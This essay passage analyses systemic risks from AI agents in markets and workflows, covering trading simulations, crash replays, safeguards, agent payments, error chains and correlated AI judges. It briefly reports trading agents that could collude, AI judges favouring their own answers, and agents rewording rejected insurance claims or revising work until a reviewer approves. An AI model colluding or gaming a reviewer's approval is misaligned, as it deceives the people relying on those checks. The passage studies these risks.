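Ordinary volatility barely changes. In one ten-year run, it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. That fits Danielsson and Uthemann's expectation that AI could leave normal days calm while making the worst days worse.

Kohli then replayed seven real declines, adding agents that managed 10% of the market.

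| Episode | Fall without agents | Change in the fall with agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | +2.53 |
| 2000–01, technology shares | 26.3% | +1.09 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.48 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.78 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.88 |
| 2020, Covid-19 | 39.7% | +8.58 |
| 2022, slow decline | 17.8% | −0.15 |

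The 2020 figure of 858 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) stands out because that crash was so fast. In 2008 the agents sold early and began buying back before the market reached its lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller. The results for 2018 and 2022 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The replays treat the actual price path as entirely external. But real investors in 2020 were already reacting to each other and to volatility, so endogenous selling caused part of the original 39.7% fall. If AI advisers replaced some of those investors instead of being added to them, the extra fall could be smaller.

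### Why more providers didn't reduce the selling

Spreading clients over more AI providers, a seemingly obvious remedy for the similarity of the agents' views, made no detectable difference to tail losses. When Kohli replaced the concentrated market with ten equally large providers, tail losses rose by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%.

Agents' views mostly move money from one share to another. If every agent prefers one computer maker to another, the first share becomes too expensive and the second too cheap, but total investment in shares hardly changes. The whole market falls only if agents cut their total shareholdings together, and they do that mainly because of their risk rules.

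In some tests, more varied views even made market-wide losses slightly larger. This comes from the assumption that price impact grows with the square root of unfilled orders. Suppose nobody has recently traded two shares, and agents then sell one unit of each. Both prices, and therefore their average, fall by 1. If shared opinions had instead already produced four units of net buying in one share and four of net selling in the other, their prices would start 2 too high and 2 too low. Selling one more unit of each would then leave imbalances of +3 and −5, and prices 1.73 too high and 2.24 too low, so the average would fall by only 0.25. Crowded bets on individual shares can therefore reduce the market-wide loss from a general sale. When Kohli made impact proportional to sales, this effect largely disappeared, but concentrated views still didn't raise market-wide losses.

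Provider concentration matters when one provider's model fails. Kohli made some agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell 1.05% when the error affected a provider with 80% of clients, but only 0.19% when it affected one of ten equally sized providers. An error that reached every provider caused a fall of about 1.2%, however many providers there were.

The result also depends on how cautious the simulated advisers are. Their opinions make a client's returns differ from those of the standard mix by only about 0.8% a year. A real language model might tell its clients to sell everything, as three models did when Wang and Saxena showed them a fake press release. If many advisers gave that advice at once, their shared view could cause market-wide selling even without a risk rule.

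### Varying and slowing the automatic rules

Safeguards aimed at the rules themselves worked much better. Kohli favours combining three measures. Agents get different volatility limits, loss thresholds and ways of estimating volatility. They spread their trades over five days. If their combined trading exceeds 20% of the market's normal daily volume, a cap holds it to 10%.

| Safeguard | Change in tail losses |
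|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | about 0 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Varied rules | −52% |
| Cap on trading | −35% |
| Varied rules, spread trades and cap together | −63% |

On its own, the cap applied on about 15% of days. Combined with the other measures, it applied on fewer than 1%, because the agents rarely tried to trade so much at once. In the replay of 2020, the combination reduced the extra fall from 8.58 to 2.52 percentage points, although the second figure has a margin of error of 2.63. One intervention, adding random noise to each agent's views, backfired: it led to far more trading, lowered clients' returns and, at the highest setting, raised tail losses by 12%.

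The more effective remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When every agent had a volatility limit, varying the limits across agents cut tail losses by 65%, while slower trading cut them by only 19%. Most of the volatility came from outside the agents' own trading, so selling more slowly didn't remove the signal to sell. When every agent had a loss rule instead, slower trading cut tail losses by 34%. Varying the loss thresholds made no clear difference, because clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reached them at different times.

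Each client keeps some form of protection under these safeguards, which on average cost clients nothing measurable. But an individual client could lose money by waiting five days to sell in a crash. A firm whose agents sold at once would get better prices than firms that followed the rule, so firms might not keep following it voluntarily.

### A fragility index

Kohli also proposes an index that a supervisor could calculate without seeing any client's account. It needs the agents' total net purchases each day, public share prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices:

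index = 10,000 × impact factor × market volatility × √(variability of agents' trading) / (1 − loop gain)

Market volatility figures are daily. The variability of agents' trading is the standard deviation of their net purchases as a fraction of normal daily volume. The loop gain is an estimate of how far the market moves when agents trade, multiplied by an estimate of how much agents trade after the market moves.

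For example, with an impact factor of 1, daily volatility of 1.2%, trading variability of 4% and a loop gain of 0.05, the index is about 25. If trading variability rises to 16%, the index doubles to about 50. In the simulations, tail losses rose almost in proportion to the index.

To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 five-year markets with widely varying settings and used the index from the first half of each to predict tail losses in the second half. He fitted the relationship on 160 markets and applied it to the other 80, where the index explained 56% of the variation in the logarithm of tail losses (a hold-out R² of 0.56). Its predictions were typically off by 0.39 percentage points, which is large next to a median loss of 0.87%. Provider concentration had no predictive value.

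The test is limited evidence about real markets for two reasons. The formula came from the same theory as the simulated markets, so it was more likely to work there than elsewhere. And leaving out the loop gain didn't lower the R², because the gain was small in most of these markets. The results therefore show that the index can detect large, irregular trading by agents, but they are only a weak test of whether feedback can be measured before it becomes dangerous.

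The index needs only totals, so firms don't have to share their clients' individual trades, which they might be reluctant to do. They can combine the totals by encrypted methods, with random noise added to protect individuals. A related calculation of the effective number of investors had a typical error of 0.2% with 100,000 clients under the strictest privacy setting.

### Assumptions about price impact and other traders

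The square-root law has good support for single large orders that a trader carries out in pieces. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) found that it held across the stocks on the Tokyo exchange. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) reconstructed such orders from anonymous trades in Apple shares and found that the law fitted them much better than a model in which impact is proportional to size.

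Kohli applies the law to the combined unfilled orders of all AI-advised clients over many days, but buyers may respond differently to a whole population of sellers than to one. The simulation also removes a fixed 5% of the remaining imbalance each day. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, reports that the impact of individual trades fades ever more slowly, with the inverse square root of time.

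The safeguards remained effective when Kohli changed these assumptions. Across 14 variations, including impact proportional to size and faster or slower recovery, the combination cut tail losses by 59% to 70%. The losses themselves varied much more, from 0.93% to 3.09%. The claim that sell-offs limit themselves also depends on the assumptions. When Kohli let buyers retreat more sharply in turbulent markets, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely without the safeguards, while all three stayed stable with them.

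Investors who don't use AI appear in the model only through the price-impact formula, so none of them can recognise a bargain or anticipate a sale. Bargain hunters would make the falls smaller, but traders who anticipate sales could make them larger. Spreading trades over five days might make sales easier to anticipate, because agents that sell a fifth of an order each day leave a backlog, as the portfolio insurers did in October 1987, and other agents could learn to detect it.

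## Agent-to-agent trade and payments in use

Outside simulations, few purchases yet seem to have an AI agent on both sides. Nobody can give a reliable percentage, partly because descriptions of "agentic" trade mix different uses. A fund manager may ask an AI system to summarise company reports and then place the trades herself. A shopper's agent may order shoes from a website that people run. The simulated feedback between agents requires the seller to also have an agent that sets prices, negotiates or chooses what to stock.

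*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) defines "agentic finance" to include information processing, decision support and monitoring as well as trade execution. A bank whose analysts use an AI research assistant would therefore count, even if a person made every trade. The definition suits Gong's purpose of mapping the field, but an adoption figure based on it would be of very little use for measuring trade between agents.

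In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents to recommend purchases, while people still carried out the transactions (Breeden, 2026). Technology and payment companies were working to automate the transactions too, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge. Britain's competition regulator had given a similar description in March.

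*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found that organisations already used agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. Agents were only beginning to interact across organisations, and some were dealing with strangers on the open internet.

Even fast adoption produces little two-sided trade at first. If a fraction a of purchases have an agent on the buyer's side, a fraction b have one on the seller's side, and the two are unrelated, then

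share with an agent on both sides = a × b

If agents handle 10% of buying and 10% of selling, and buyers and sellers are matched at random, 1% of purchases have an agent on both sides. At 30% each, the share is 9%, and it reaches half only at about 71% each. If agents seek each other out, for example because they can settle a deal faster, the share could be much higher, up to the smaller of the agents' shares of buying and selling. A survey that measures only how many shoppers use agents can't distinguish these cases.

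### How agents pay

Aldridge notes that agents now have shared protocols for using tools, making payments and proving identity. One payment protocol, x402, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets agents pay for things online without anyone opening an account or typing in a card number. For example, an agent asks a web server for a weather forecast, and the server replies with a price of one cent and a payment address. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar), repeats its request with the payment attached, and gets the forecast.

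Many such payments have an agent on only one side, because the server charges the same posted price to anyone who pays. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in 2025, also requires an agent only on the buyer's side. It lets a shopper's assistant pass an order to a merchant's existing checkout system, so the merchant needs only software to receive the order.

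According to Aldridge, none of the agent protocols decides who gets a scarce good. If two agents want the last room in a hotel, a payment protocol can carry either agent's money, but the hotel has to choose between them. Aldridge thinks the rules for making such choices matter a great deal, and cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs bid at random. The programs achieved nearly the same efficiency as human traders, but only when the researchers barred them from trading at a loss. So good market rules can make up for poor traders, but agents that buy through a payment protocol get only the rules each seller uses.

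### Payments that don't correspond to purchases

Payments on a public blockchain let researchers look for decoupling unusually directly. The reported state is the number or value of payments, and the true state is how much people or firms bought because they wanted the goods or services. The two can differ when someone pays themselves.

Suppose a promoter controls two digital wallets, A and B. The promoter sends $100 from A to B as payment for "data", then sends it back, and does this 50 times. The ledger shows $5,000 of purchases, although the promoter still has the original $100 and nobody has received anything useful. At one cent each, the 100 transfers cost $1. A scheme that rewards users with tokens worth 0.5% of their spending would pay the promoter $25.

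An analyst can look for traces of this in the ledger, which records the paying wallet, the receiving wallet, the amount and the time of each payment. She can check whether the same source funded both wallets and whether the money soon returns to the payer. Long runs of identical payments at regular intervals are also suspicious, especially if they stop when a rewards scheme ends. She can then treat linked wallets as a single owner and count only the payments that leave the group, which in the example reduces the volume from $5,000 to zero.

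This is similar to comparing gross trading with changes in net positions, which revealed that fast traders were reselling to one another in the Flash Crash. However, those traders did trade with separate firms.

The method can overstate or understate the artificial share. A company may have good reasons to let its own agents pay one another, such as charging one department for another's computing. A payment service may fund wallets for thousands of unrelated customers, making them look like a single owner. But a careful promoter can fund each wallet separately and add random delays to avoid detection. Any estimate of the artificial share therefore depends on the analyst's rules, and a single percentage is of little use without them.

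In early 2026, Artemis, a crypto-data company, classed a large part of x402 payments as gamed. This is good evidence that payment counts overstated use, but weaker evidence of endogenous risk, because people can create fake payments deliberately. The risk would grow if other agents chose suppliers by their number of past sales, because they would then send real money to the sellers with the largest number of fake sales.

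Payments can also be genuine without being purchases by agents. In October 2025, x402 activity jumped when people used the protocol to buy a speculative token called PING, at about a dollar a batch. A test for self-dealing would correctly not flag these payments, because the buyers paid somebody else. But the jump reflected demand for a new token and provided almost no evidence of how many AI agents were buying services.

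### Software on both sides of a crypto trade

Crypto networks also have a great deal of trade between programs that aren't AI agents. Aldridge describes how blockchains replaced dealers with automated market makers, which are pools of two assets that quote prices by formula. In a common design, the quantities of the two assets multiplied together must stay constant:

x × y = k

A pool with 100 coins and $300,000 quotes about $3,000 a coin. If someone buys 10 coins, the pool has 90 left and must hold $333,333, so the buyer pays $33,333 and the quoted price rises to about $3,700. The formula contains no estimate of what a coin is worth. If coins still cost $3,000 elsewhere, an arbitrageur can buy 10 there, sell them to the pool for $33,333, and bring the quoted price back down. The pool's price stays accurate only because traders keep comparing it with outside prices.

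Programs can also react to an order before it goes through. Blockchains process transactions in batches, and a participant called a block builder decides which to include and in what sequence. A builder who sees the order for 10 coins can buy 5 first for $15,789. The buyer then has to pay $37,152 for the 10 coins, and the builder sells the 5 coins back for $19,608. The builder's profit of about $3,800, before fees, equals the extra amount the buyer paid. A buyer can limit this loss by setting a maximum price.

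An AI agent that trades on such a network deals with software from the start, and it can lose money because of how other programs react, even if it has valued the coin correctly. But neither the pool nor the block builder needs a language model, and both existed before today's AI agents. Counting every trade between programs as agent-to-agent trade would therefore greatly overstate how common it is.

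### AI in securities trading

Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational work such as research, though this could change quickly. Her source was a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. Practitioners may not know what their competitors use, and a firm with a profitable trading agent has a strong reason to keep it secret.

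Gong wrote in April that autonomous trading was moving from prototype to early deployment. The works Gong cites for this are mostly research systems, plus a live test of language-model traders in share and crypto markets. They show that such agents can work but do not measure how much they trade. In the near term, Gong expects agents to serve as supervised assistants, monitoring tools and tightly limited execution programs, with people making the decisions.

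European stock markets offer a comparison from older automated venues. Their periodic auctions collect orders for a short time and then trade them all at one price. Aldridge reports a 2019 finding by the European securities regulator that 99.9% of the orders sent to these auctions were priced from elsewhere. About 80% of orders traded halfway between the best buying and selling prices on the ordinary exchange.

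In the model where agents copy the last market price, these orders put almost no weight on an independent valuation. This did no obvious harm because the copied prices came from a large market with many informed traders. A venue can report accurate prices this way for years even if none of its own traders would notice an error. Copying could do harm if agents also did most of the trading on the ordinary exchange and took their prices from recent trades.

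### Trials with real goods

Small trials let us judge fairly well what each item cost or was worth, which large payment records don't. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claude didn't take up the offer. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts.

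The buyers were people, so these errors can occur without a second agent. Claude could have checked each price against an invoice but often didn't. In a later phase of the trial, with newer models and better tools, Anthropic made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and weeks of trading at a loss became rare. Forcing the agent to check a number from outside the conversation seems to have helped a lot, but a seller of freelance work or antiques would have no invoice to check.

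Anthropic's later classified-ads market had agents on both sides. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. In one version of the market, a stronger Claude model sold a broken folding bike for $65. In a parallel version, a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. At least in this case, the price depended partly on the agent's skill at haggling.

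That isn't decoupling in the market as a whole. Any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum divides the gain between them, and the bike still goes to someone who wants it. A one-week market among colleagues also left little opportunity for resale or for earlier prices to influence later ones.

### What the Bank of England has seen and what it expects

The Bank of England has probably discussed this subject more openly than most supervisors, and its warnings became more specific over about a year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. He named herding and closer links between important parts of the market as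 possible future risks.

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations, and was studying with other countries' authorities how AI agents might affect trading.

In her June speech, Breeden feared that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make prices more volatile under stress, especially if their objectives had drifted from the ones their firms gave them. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, using simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She suggested that the work could also test remedies, such as building public-policy goals into agents' objectives or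 halting trading across a whole market when faulty models cause a collapse.

She also said that having humans check every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. If she is right, supervisors will need other ways to notice a bad price.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech called *Principals and Agents*. He said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Experiments in which learning programs colluded in simulated markets support the concern about collusion, but they don't show whether it is happening on a real exchange. Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee's own assessment considered agents that react to similar information or deal with each other across institutions, according to *Bank warns over autonomous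 financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026). This too was a warning about what could happen as use expands.

I take these warnings seriously as the judgement of people who understand market infrastructure and can question the firms involved. But they shouldn't count as extra field evidence, because they rest largely on theory and simulations that researchers have already published.

### Why nobody can read off the share

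Trading venues rarely label orders that come from AI agents. European and British rules require investment firms to tell regulators which person or algorithm made a trading decision, but an algorithm's identification code doesn't show whether the algorithm is a language model or a fixed rule. Sorting accounts by behaviour, as Kirilenko and colleagues did for the Flash Crash, wouldn't reliably identify AI agents either, because an agent that keeps its positions small and trades quickly would look much like any other fast trader.

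A shopping agent that uses its principal's browser and bank card can look like the principal. If agents consistently used identity protocols, a merchant could count the orders that arrived with an agent's credentials. Counting purchases with agents on both sides would also require a label for the merchant's own pricing software.

How much agent trade anyone can observe also depends on who runs the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents from several organisations on a platform with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. Anthropic could count every deal in its classified market because it ran all the agents. A shopping platform could count the deals on its own site and might publish the total. The open internet has no operator who could supply a count, and Reid and colleagues expect failures across whole populations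 of agents there.

Nobody seems to have traced a large financial loss to AI agents dealing with each other. In the crypto sell-off of October 2025, exchanges used fixed rules, not AI agents, to close out indebted traders' positions. The lack of such losses is mildly reassuring, but over so short a period it is weak evidence of safety. A market with a 1 in 500 chance of crashing on any trading day would still have about a 61% chance of getting through a 250-day trading year without a crash.

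Low volume weakens the evidence further, because the loop gain κ depends on how much the agents hold. Suppose, for illustration, that κ is 0.025 for every 1% of a market that agents manage. At a 2% share, κ is 0.05, and a 1% shock becomes a fall of 1.05%, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary trading. At 20% the same shock becomes a fall of 2%, and at 36% a fall of 10%. The agents would be following the same rules throughout, but nothing in their record at 2% would have looked wrong.

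## Workflows in which AI agents hand work to other AI agents

AI agents also pass work to each other without anyone buying or selling anything. For example, one agent writes a report, another checks it, and a third acts on the result. These workflows have no price, so the reported state S is a document, score or approval, and the true state F is whether the work is good.

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a workflow in which 44 agents decide how an institution should divide its money among 18 types of asset. A "macro" agent reads economic data and decides which phase the economy is in. Other agents use its conclusion to forecast the return on each type of asset. Twenty-one more each propose a portfolio, then criticise and vote on each other's proposals, and a final agent combines the surviving proposals and writes a memo for the board. People write the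 investment policy at the start and read the memo at the end. All three researchers co-founded the same company, and they ran the system once, as an illustration, so the paper shows how such a workflow operates but is not good evidence of how well it performs.

### Errors that build up along a chain

If each step of a workflow is right 98% of the time and relies on the step before, and nobody checks the work against anything outside the workflow, the chance that the result is right after n steps is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 67% for 20 steps and 36% for 50.

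That calculation assumes that no agent ever fixes an earlier mistake. Let e be the chance that a step spoils sound work, r the chance that it repairs faulty work, and u the share of work that is faulty. Then

u after a step = u × (1 − r) + (1 − u) × e

and in a long chain u settles at e/(e + r). The table shows the share of work that is right when e is 2%.

| Steps | No repair | Each step repairs 10% of faulty work | Each step repairs 50% |
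|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 85% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 83% | 96% |

Even a modest repair rate stops the decline, so a lot depends on whether later agents can recognise an earlier agent's mistake.

Teams of agents seem to cope much better with a mistake when it reaches only one of them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents. They tried three Qwen models in six layouts, including a chain, a debate and a vote, and planted errors either in one agent's input or in the input all the agents shared. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Without planted errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every layout, but it still lost 21 to 33 points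 when the shared input was wrong.

So the no-repair formula is probably too pessimistic about isolated slips, and the bigger danger is a mistake that every agent has read. In Ang and colleagues' system, the macro agent's verdict is one such shared input. If the agent misjudges the economy, all the return forecasts start from the same mistake, and the vote among portfolios can't remove it. Stronger agents than those in the experiment might question a bad document more often. The oldest of the three Qwen models answered only 30% to 40% of questions correctly in some layouts, even without planted errors.

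*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that chains of agents correct their own errors. The study used 500 short chains in which each agent revised earlier answers. In three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

The published totals suggest a simpler explanation for the drop. Half the chains had two agents and half had three, so there were 500 first answers, 500 second answers and 250 third answers. GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 500 answers, and LLaMA-3 wrote 250, which had an average score of 0.272. LLaMA-3 therefore appears to have written all the third answers. If so, the score may have fallen because LLaMA-3 makes fewer unsupported claims, regardless of what it reads first. Settling this would require running the models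 in a different order.

### Reviewers with the author's blind spots

The usual remedy for errors is a reviewer. How much a reviewer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose each of them gets a proportion p of cases wrong, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The reviewer then misses this share of the author's errors:

p + ρ × (1 − p)

If the author and reviewer agents each make mistakes in 8% of documents (p) and their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 8% of the author's mistakes, and fewer than one document in a hundred goes out wrong. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.56, the reviewer misses about 60% of the mistakes, and nearly five documents in a hundred go out wrong. A reviewer that always repeats the author's mistakes would miss all of them, and its approval would add no information.

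Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the figure of 0.56 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. The figure is the average correlation between the errors of recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general set of 400 pairs. Those judges were choosing between answers, so applying their correlation to an author and a reviewer is an extrapolation.

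A vote among the three judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for one judge on average. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below the average judge's 71%.

In a separate group of ten weaker judges, the average correlation was only 0.21, but by the formula Kohli applied to investors, the group is still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the vote only from 90% to 91.5%, because the weak models were wrong more often.

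This overlap occurs across many models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option, even when they came from different companies. When used as judges, the models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

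Even a reviewer built on a different type of system may miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these errors may be cases where human raters followed an unwritten convention. If so, better instructions would correct the judges with less effort than adding a new reviewer would.

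#### Favouring their own answers

A judge can also overrate an answer because it resembles what the judge would have written. This bias is hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a strong model may score its own answers highly because they are better. Evaluators can separate bias from quality by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with an outside score for the same answer.

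*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models judge medical answers, including their own, and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when nobody told the judges who had written what. A Qwen model's answers came first in under 1% of judgements, but Qwen still rated them higher than the panel did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect. But the bias is not universal. *UDA* (2025) reports tests in which some judges underrated their own answers by as much as 38%, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%.

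A firm can avoid most of this favouritism by using a different model as the reviewer, although two models from the same company may still favour each other's work. Changing the model does much less to reduce shared blind spots.

### Drift in long conversations

Agents that exchange many messages can also change one another. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured how far apart the replies were.

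When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than the two models' usual patterns. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' patterns, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does.

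Agreement was less predictable. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions, and GPT models that Ko and Geiping had told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok kept its assigned position throughout. Models talking to copies of themselves did not reliably become more extreme.

The drift suggests that an agent told to act as a critic may not stay critical. It doesn't show that the models became less accurate, because these debates had no right answers. Ang and colleagues include an agent that looks for the portfolio most unlike the others. It finds that portfolio by calculation, so the other agents can't talk it out of disagreeing, as they could with a reviewer that argues in words.

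Ko and Geiping also recount a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols, possibly because each copy slightly exaggerated its partner's tone. A defined task and a limit on the number of turns make this drift less likely in a workflow.

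### Job applications after AI

Some documents are useful to their readers partly because they take effort to write. Suppose half of a job's applicants are strong. Strong applicants find it easy to explain how they would do the work, so 80% of them send a tailored letter, compared with 20% of weak ones. An employer who receives a tailored letter can be 80% sure that its sender is strong. If AI then writes tailored letters for 95% of both groups, that probability drops to 50%. This is the same as for an applicant picked at random, so a tailored letter no longer helps the employer choose.

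Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found much the same thing on Freelancer.com, where people bid for one-off coding jobs and attach a short written proposal. They used the site's records to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job and how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Applicants who wrote better-tailored proposals had also put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job.

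Afterwards, employers were much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, workers had put less effort into the better-tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the earlier data and simulated the same market without informative proposals. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation and other visible details couldn't replace the proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The total loss was small, about 1% of the market's gains, because employers who hired weaker workers also paid less. These figures come from a simulation, but the fall in what employers would pay for tailoring comes directly from the site's records.

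The study covers AI use by applicants only. Favouritism between models matters when employers also use AI to read applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common, had seven language models write their own versions, and then used the models as screeners. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés.

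A screening score of this sort partly measures which model an applicant used. Applicants who learn this have a reason to switch to the employer's model, and if they all do, the advantage disappears and the résumés become harder to tell apart. Telling the screener to ignore where a résumé came from, or taking a vote that included smaller models, cut the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier and didn't follow real applicants or employers.

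Even when firms use different AI screeners, a misjudged applicant may not get another chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of them got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked them independently and at random. The harm comes from correlated errors, which make a good applicant whom one model underrates likely to do badly with the others. Exclusion alone doesn't prove such errors, because 20 firms with perfect judgement would all pick the same quarter and turn away the other 75%.

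#### Scientific papers and insurance claims

The same loss of information could affect scientific review. Xu and colleagues note that researchers use language models to improve manuscripts, while conferences and journals have begun to try them in peer review. A clear, well-organised manuscript will be weaker evidence of a careful researcher if any researcher can produce one with a model.

In medical billing, repeated attempts could get unjustified claims approved. Suppose a hospital's agent writes the case for a treatment and an insurer's agent decides whether to pay. The insurer's agent accepts an unjustified claim 5% of the time. If the hospital's agent can reword rejected claims and gets up to ten tries, and each verdict is independent, the chance that an unjustified claim is approved is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The insurer could respond by demanding more detail, which the hospital's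 agent would supply, leaving both sides to handle longer documents that contained no more information about the patient. Limiting resubmissions or checking a sample of claims against test results would break this cycle.

### How far the market analogy holds

A wrong report in a workflow does not trigger margin calls or force agents to sell into a falling market, as happens in the most violent part of a market crash. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* distinguishes risks that strike suddenly, such as a power-grid blackout, from those that slowly erode something people depend on. Most workflow failures would be slow, which gives people more time to act but less reason to check for problems.

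In a one-way chain, each agent affects the ones after it, but nothing feeds back to enlarge the original error, so error accumulation isn't endogenous risk in the strict sense either. The gap between S and F comes from mistakes the agents might have made alone and from the lack of anyone to catch them.

Feedback appears when agents read each other's work repeatedly. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in groups of agents and counted how many came to rely on it. In their model, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each reader with probability β per round, and an agent that has accepted it drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, their number grows each round by a factor of

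1 − δ + β × R

where R measures how densely the agents are connected. If n agents all read each other's work, R is n − 1. In a chain that never sends work back, it is zero. This factor is the loop gain, so the claim spreads when it is above 1.

For groups without a coordinator, the best-fitting values were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ. With five agents that all read each other, the factor would be about 2.5. By the end of those runs, 98% of the agents relied on the claim. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that an error at one agent lowered accuracy by only a few points, because the two studies measure different things. An agent can repeat a false detail and still get its final answer right.

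Common inputs pose almost the same risk in agent workflows as in markets, as the shared-document experiment shows. Relying on a proxy is also a danger in both. In 2010 the fund's selling program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, even when much of that volume was resale. Similarly, an agent that revises a document until a reviewer approves it is using approval to measure quality, and its revisions make approval a less reliable measure.

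Workflows are more fragile than markets because people usually have less to gain from correcting errors in them. An investor who spots an underpriced share can profit by correcting the price, but someone who notices that an approved report is wrong usually earns nothing by pointing it out. Hiring is partly self-correcting, because an employer gains if it spots good workers whom other firms' screeners have rejected. An internal approval process corrects itself only if the firm pays somebody to look for mistakes.

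### When more agents and more checks help

Adding agents often improves the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison. It covers single agents and four kinds of team, with similar computing budgets, in 260 combinations of model, layout and task. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse depending on the task.

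The best result came from financial analysis, where a coordinator raised average scores from 0.35 to 0.63. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and another the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. The worst results came from planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. A single agent made one item in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team split recipe research, stock checks and crafting among separate agents, and used much of its budget on messages.

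Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks that a single agent already solved more than 45% of the time. As models improve, more tasks will pass that level. But the comparison gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, while a firm that adds a reviewer usually pays for extra computing as well.

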